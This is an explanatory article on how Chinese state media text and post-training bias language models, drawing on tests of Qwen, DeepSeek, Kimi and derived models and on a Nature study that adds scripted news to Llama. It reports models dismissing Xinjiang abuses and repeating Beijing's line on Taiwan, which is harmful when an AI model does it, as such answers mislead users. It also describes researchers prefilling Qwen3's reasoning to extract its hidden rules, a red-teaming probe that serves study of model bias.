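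Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model for chatbots, could discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages but followed the Party line on religious freedom and on human rights in Tibet. When asked about China's international reputation, it listed criticisms in English, Malay and Vietnamese, but not in Thai or Hindi. The newer Qwen3 refused to answer some questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. In English it called accusations of abuses in Xinjiang "an outright lie", but in Thai and Hindi it cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

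Qwen3 was least critical in English. If the amount of text on each side decided its answers, it should have been most critical in English, because so much reporting on Xinjiang is in English. The result suggests that Alibaba post-trained it on the subject in English and did less in Thai and Hindi. Qwen2.5's silence in Thai and Hindi might have a simpler cause, such as a shortage of text in those languages. Each question got at most three answers, so neither explanation is secure.

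Colville and colleagues also tried to uncover Qwen3's instructions by writing the start of its hidden reasoning and letting the model continue. In their opening, the model recalls its "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and begins a numbered list of what it must do in every answer. Qwen3 then listed rules such as keeping the answer positive and avoiding criticism. The researchers take this as evidence of Alibaba's training, but it's weak evidence because the opening presupposes that such rules exist and a language model is built to continue text plausibly. Running the same opening with France in place of China would show whether Qwen3 invents rules for any country.

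Some slanted answers can come from web searches rather than training. The website version of Kimi-K2-Thinking, Moonshot's reasoning model, could search the web. When asked to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes, it put a study tour of southern Xinjiang first in six separate attempts. One of the two universities behind the tour has worked with the Xinjiang authorities on foreign publicity. The downloaded version, which had no web access, recommended nothing, so the suggestion probably came from search results.

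### What retraining leaves behind

Models that foreign companies build on Chinese ones provide a further test, since those companies add their own post-training. Bespoke Labs, a Californian start-up, released Bespoke-Stratos-32B in January 2025. The China Media Project found that in both Chinese and English the model would recommend "respect for differing perspectives" on Taiwan and then immediately insist that the island belongs to China.

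However, the start-up's model is weak evidence about DeepSeek's data. Colville described it as trained from DeepSeek-R1, but *Guided Intelligence* describes Bespoke's models as built from both Qwen and DeepSeek. Developers can combine two models by training one on the other's answers, so the sentence about Taiwan could have come from either Qwen or DeepSeek.

Perplexity, an AI search company in San Francisco, retrained R1 specifically to remove the bias. It hired experts, built a dataset around 300 topics that China censors, and released the new model in February 2025 as R1-1776. When Colville tested the free version, most of its English answers on contentious subjects were more balanced, but its Chinese answers had hardly changed. In Chinese, it still gave the formula about Taiwan and dismissed reports of abuses in Xinjiang as "false accusations". The retraining may have failed in Chinese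 because the bias there is deeper, or just because Perplexity used too few Chinese examples.

Small changes in wording could also bring back the old answers. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, is built on DeepSeek's V3. It gave balanced information when Colville and colleagues asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", but when they misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China. The later training seems to have suppressed the original behaviour without removing it.

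A Japanese model from Abeja, built on Qwen2.5, responded to a place name in much the same way. A question about the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, got an answer acknowledging Japanese control. When the question included the Chinese name, Diaoyu, the answer claimed that the islands had been Chinese since ancient times. This is one of the few results that fit Colville's argument about proportions well. Text that uses the Chinese name is more likely to support China's claim, and a model trained to predict text would learn that connection without any special instruction. On Xinjiang, the model once wrote that it was developed by Alibaba Cloud and was "inclined to support" Beijing's official position, which seems more like a remnant of Alibaba's post-training.

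Developers can also add political caution of their own. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites a China Media Project finding that a chatbot in Uganda, fine-tuned from Qwen3, repeated Beijing's preferred account of China but also softened criticism of the Ugandan government. Chinese state text about Taiwan or Xinjiang wouldn't teach a model to protect Uganda's leaders. Either Qwen3 had learned a general deference to governments, or the Ugandan developers had trained it to be cautious about their own.

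*Guided Intelligence* reports that none of the models it tested, from ten companies, was "completely free" of information guidance. A single slanted answer is enough for a model to fail that standard. The results are also not independent, because several of the companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek and their models could inherit the same answers. The finding is therefore better evidence that guidance survives ordinary retraining than that the ten companies trained on similar data.

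The guidance may not be permanent. Colville left that question open in early 2025, and he and his colleagues later attributed the failures they saw mainly to cost. Most developers want a cheap model that works, and few have the money or the knowledge of China to look for slanted answers in several languages. The report recommends that European developers use the EU's free computing power to test which retraining methods remove the most guidance.

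## How much can state media text change a model?

Colville tests finished models and infers what was in their training data. In one of the six studies in *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues instead added state media text to a model trained on little of it and compared its answers before and after. Most of the other studies look for signs of state text in American commercial models. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to train their models to follow the Party line, so if those models favour Beijing, their training text is a more likely cause than deliberate post-training.

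### State text on the open web

The researchers study "state-coordinated media", their term for news text that the state has scripted or curated. They started with about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that, according to an earlier analysis, followed scripts from the Party's Publicity Department or another central body. They added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo (学习强国), an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Then they searched for the same wording in CulturaX, an open training dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens from web crawls, which includes 189.5 million Chinese documents.

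To compare two documents, the researchers listed every run of five consecutive words in each and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists. The score goes from 0, when the documents share no runs, to 1, when the lists are identical. If no run occurs twice in a document, the score is the number of shared runs divided by the square root of the product of the two totals. For example, an article with 100 runs and a web page with 400 that share 40 would score 40/√(100 × 400), or 0.2, the lowest score the researchers counted as a match. Two assistants checked pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 and thought that 86 and 95 percent of them, respectively, involved copying from each other or from a common source.

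About 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, the rate was between 3 and 24 percent. It was highest for plenums of the Party's Central Committee, according to the project's web page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* The rate for documents about football and the weather was close to the overall rate. State text can therefore make up a large share of a corpus's material on Chinese politics even when it is a tiny share of the whole corpus.

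Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64 percent is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because it sets wording copied anywhere on the web against pages from a single site. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, 0.13 percent of documents matched, which lowers the ratio to about 12.

Most matching pages share only some passages with a state article, so state text makes up less than 1.64 percent of the words. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites. Others came from the websites of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer, and from a site for reading fiction. The study confirms that developers who gather Chinese web pages pick up state text even without using an official corpus. It is not evidence that anyone uses the People's Daily collection, because all of this text reached CulturaX through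 web crawling.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what five of the companies' models had memorised. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and compared its continuation with the real ending. A continuation counted as memorised if changing fewer than 40 percent of the characters would turn it into the real ending. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as many as in a comparison set of phrases typical of other Chinese web pages.

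The state phrases were also harder to guess. In a sample of CulturaX, 44 percent of the openings in the comparison set had only one continuation, against 6 percent of the state openings. So the state phrases probably appeared often in the models' training data. But the 3 to 10 percent figure does not measure the share of state text in that data, because the researchers deliberately chose phrases that a model was likely to memorise. They also tested longer passages picked at random from widely printed articles, and models reproduced these less often. In one case, the opening stopped at the second of eight principles for the Party's policy on talent, and Claude Opus supplied most of the rest almost word for word.

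### Adding state text to a model

For the experiment itself, the researchers used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023 and had trained on very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on three sets of Chinese documents, producing three versions of the model:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
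- ordinary CulturaX pages of similar length, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated media

Each version then received the same post-training, about 6,700 mostly English examples of instructions and answers. The researchers asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original model, which had received the same post-training, and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen each version's answers about half the time.

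After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer to almost 80 percent of the 144 questions. The other two sets also made it more favourable, but less so. The unscripted newspaper articles are the most useful control, because they cover similar subjects in the same years and also come from state-controlled newspapers. The additional shift from the scripted articles probably comes from their wording or what they leave out. The match is loose, however, because the topics were as broad as "business and finance".

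The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. Some changed completely. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both answered that it was. After 64,000 examples, the version trained on scripted news answered that it was not and called China a democratic country. Other answers had less room to change. The original model already described local elections in China as fair "to a certain extent", and the scripted-news version only dropped the qualification. When GPT-4o rated each answer on its own instead of comparing two, scripted news again had the largest effect.

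This took only 6,400 examples of at most 512 tokens each, or no more than 3.3 million tokens, about one part in 600,000 of the 2 trillion that Llama 2 was trained on. But the same amount scattered through an ordinary pretraining run would probably have much less effect. The model saw the scripted news near the end of its training, when examples tend to have more influence, and it had seen little other Chinese text, unlike a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

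The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, and reached the same conclusions, so the result isn't specific to one older model. Both models are small by current standards, though. The effect also spread to other languages in both models. For Llama 2, it was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese training text. English answers shifted less, and answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China.

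### The same question in two languages

If state text mainly affects answers in the language it's written in, commercial models' answers should be more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same 70 questions about China in both languages. They translated the answers so that both in each pair were in the same language, and nine assistants chose the more favourable one without knowing which language each question had been asked in. On average, 75.3 percent of the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

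When an AI judge compared answers to a larger set of questions, the Chinese answer won between 69 percent (Claude Sonnet) and 88 percent (Claude Opus) of the time. Correcting the judge's errors against a sample of human ratings barely changed the results. The pattern also held for 822 real requests to ChatGPT that mentioned Xi or the Party.

A language gap could have causes other than state media. People writing in Chinese may be fonder of China than people writing in English, even when nobody scripts what they write. Several of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no such pattern for Britain and the United States. This rules out a general tendency to be more positive in Chinese, but ordinary Chinese writers might also favour those countries. The case for state media therefore depends heavily on the Llama experiment, in which scripted news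 had more effect than other Chinese text.

The researchers also compared DeepSeek's R1 with GPT-4o. R1 gave the answer more favourable to China 99 percent of the time, in English as well as Chinese. GPT-4o had apparently memorised some state phrases too, so exposure to such text can't fully explain R1's answers. DeepSeek may have trained on much more of that text, but the result also fits the evidence from R1's later update that post-training matters a great deal.

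The last of the six studies looks beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models about each country's government, institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The models tended to be more favourable in the national language than in English for countries with the least press freedom. For countries with the most, the answers differed little or were slightly more critical in the national language.

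The result was similar with Spanish in place of English. It didn't appear in questions about China and the United States, so the models weren't just more positive about every country in languages such as Turkmen. But countries without a free press differ in other ways, including their wealth and how much people publish in their languages, and the researchers accept that the country study's correlation can't establish the cause by itself. They later replicated the memorisation, language and country results with the newest models available when the paper came out.

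### The same text in pretraining and post-training

An official corpus contains far more text than the Llama experiment used, but a developer would normally mix it with a much larger amount of other text. The 50 billion tokens of approved text released in 2023 would make up 0.33 percent of a pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens.

The share could be much higher on politically important subjects. Suppose 10 billion of those 50 billion tokens are about Chinese politics, and the rest of the training data contains another 15 billion on the subject. Official text would then supply 40 percent of the training text on Chinese politics. The 10 and 15 billion figures are invented, but CulturaX shows the same kind of concentration.

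Much less text would be enough to change a model in post-training. If the 790,000 question-and-answer pairs in the People's Daily corpus average 200 tokens each, they come to 158 million tokens, about 0.001 percent of the same pretraining run. But if they were added to the 1.5 million post-training examples that DeepSeek reported for V3, they would make up 34 percent of the examples. They would also come late in training, in the question-and-answer form in which people use a chatbot.

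### Data made to teach values

Several Chinese projects have tried to teach values directly through post-training. The closest in name to the People's Daily corpus is *CMV-LLM*, short for "China's mainstream values large language model". Its developers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on large Chinese datasets they had curated to change its "ideological stance". They reported that it reflected China's mainstream values more accurately than popular models did on a test of national values. But the model's description doesn't identify the datasets or give the scores, so readers can't judge how large the change was or which text caused it.

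The Chinese Value Rule Corpus (CVC, now called C-VARC) is much better documented. In *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 257,609 short rules of behaviour and sorted them under the Party's twelve core socialist values. Many are ordinary morality, such as "Raiding ancient tombs is immoral behavior." Others follow Chinese policy more closely. For example, the instructions to reviewers replace a rule approving of paying surrogate mothers with one calling surrogacy illegal and unethical.

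People's Daily articles supplied only 8,442 of the initial 262,089 rules, or 3.2 percent. More than a quarter came from two English-language collections, which an AI model had filtered to fit the Chinese framework. Training a model on this corpus therefore can't show what training on People's Daily alone would do.

Wu and colleagues tested most of the models in their paper without training them. They gave seven existing models 170 scenarios, each with three possible responses: one based on a C-VARC rule, one based on a rival rule from the English-language collections, and a distractor. On politics, the three Chinese models chose the C-VARC response 84 percent of the time on average, and the four American models chose it 37 percent of the time, just above the third expected from random choice. Five Chinese volunteers chose it 86 percent of the time. These results show that the models already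 differed, but they don't explain why. The researchers also gave 17 models moral dilemmas built from conflicting rules, again without training the models.

The researchers trained only two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on 5,000 questions and answers. A DeepSeek model wrote the questions from C-VARC rules, then answered them without access to the rules. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on 5,000 pairs whose questions were based only on the name of a value, such as patriotism. The table gives the models' scores on CMoralEval, a Chinese test of moral judgement.

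| Model | Before training | Trained with value names | Trained with C-VARC rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.5% | 83.1% | 86.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.9% | 53.1% | 66.0% |

Compared with the original models, training with the rules brought modest gains on a test of morality, 4.6 points for Qwen and 3.1 for Llama. The paper emphasises a gain of almost 13 points for Llama, but that is measured against the version trained with value names, which had become worse than the original. The training experiments did not test political answers, such as whether Taiwan is part of China.

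Another project, *Adversarial Alignment* (2026), is more openly political. One of its prompts tells a model to correct anything that violates national ideology and to give "full recognition" to content that supports the national line. This is much closer to information guidance than to censorship.

Changing a model's broader values may be harder than changing its political answers. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared the survey answers of 20 Chinese and American models with those of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like the Americans, and only slightly less so if they were made in China or answering in Chinese. The paper suggests that standard post-training, with its emphasis on avoiding harm, is partly responsible. This is consistent with the Llama experiment, because the surveys and the political questions measure different things. A model can answer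 questions about family or fairness like an American and still repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan.

### Can further training undo the effect?

The most direct evidence comes from a variation on the Llama 2 experiment, in which Waight and colleagues replaced the English post-training examples with Chinese translations. The models trained on scripted news still became more favourable to China, but by less. The examples were ordinary instructions, not corrections of propaganda, so even neutral post-training seems to weaken the effect when it is in Chinese. If most of Perplexity's new examples were in English, this may help explain why its retrained R1 improved more in English than in Chinese, though the retraining also had to counteract DeepSeek's own post-training.

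A company could also remove the language gap by having its chatbot translate every question into English before answering. Users would then get similar answers in both languages. The influence of state text would still be in the model's weights, but comparing Chinese and English answers would no longer reveal that influence.

Developers can also steer a model's answers without retraining it. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) describes a way to do this by adjusting the model's internal calculations while it runs. The goal is to move models towards "Chinese Social Values", which the paper presents as traditional virtues, although the twelve on its list are the Party's core socialist values. The same technique might move a model away from official positions, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who downloaded the model would have to apply the adjustment again.

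A test of reversal should start with the Llama model trained on scripted news, because researchers know exactly what it was trained on. They could train it further on balanced Chinese answers about some political subjects, then ask newly worded questions about those subjects and about others left out of the training. They would also need to check its general abilities, because Llama's score dropped after training with value names, which shows that even well-intentioned training on 5,000 examples can make a model worse.
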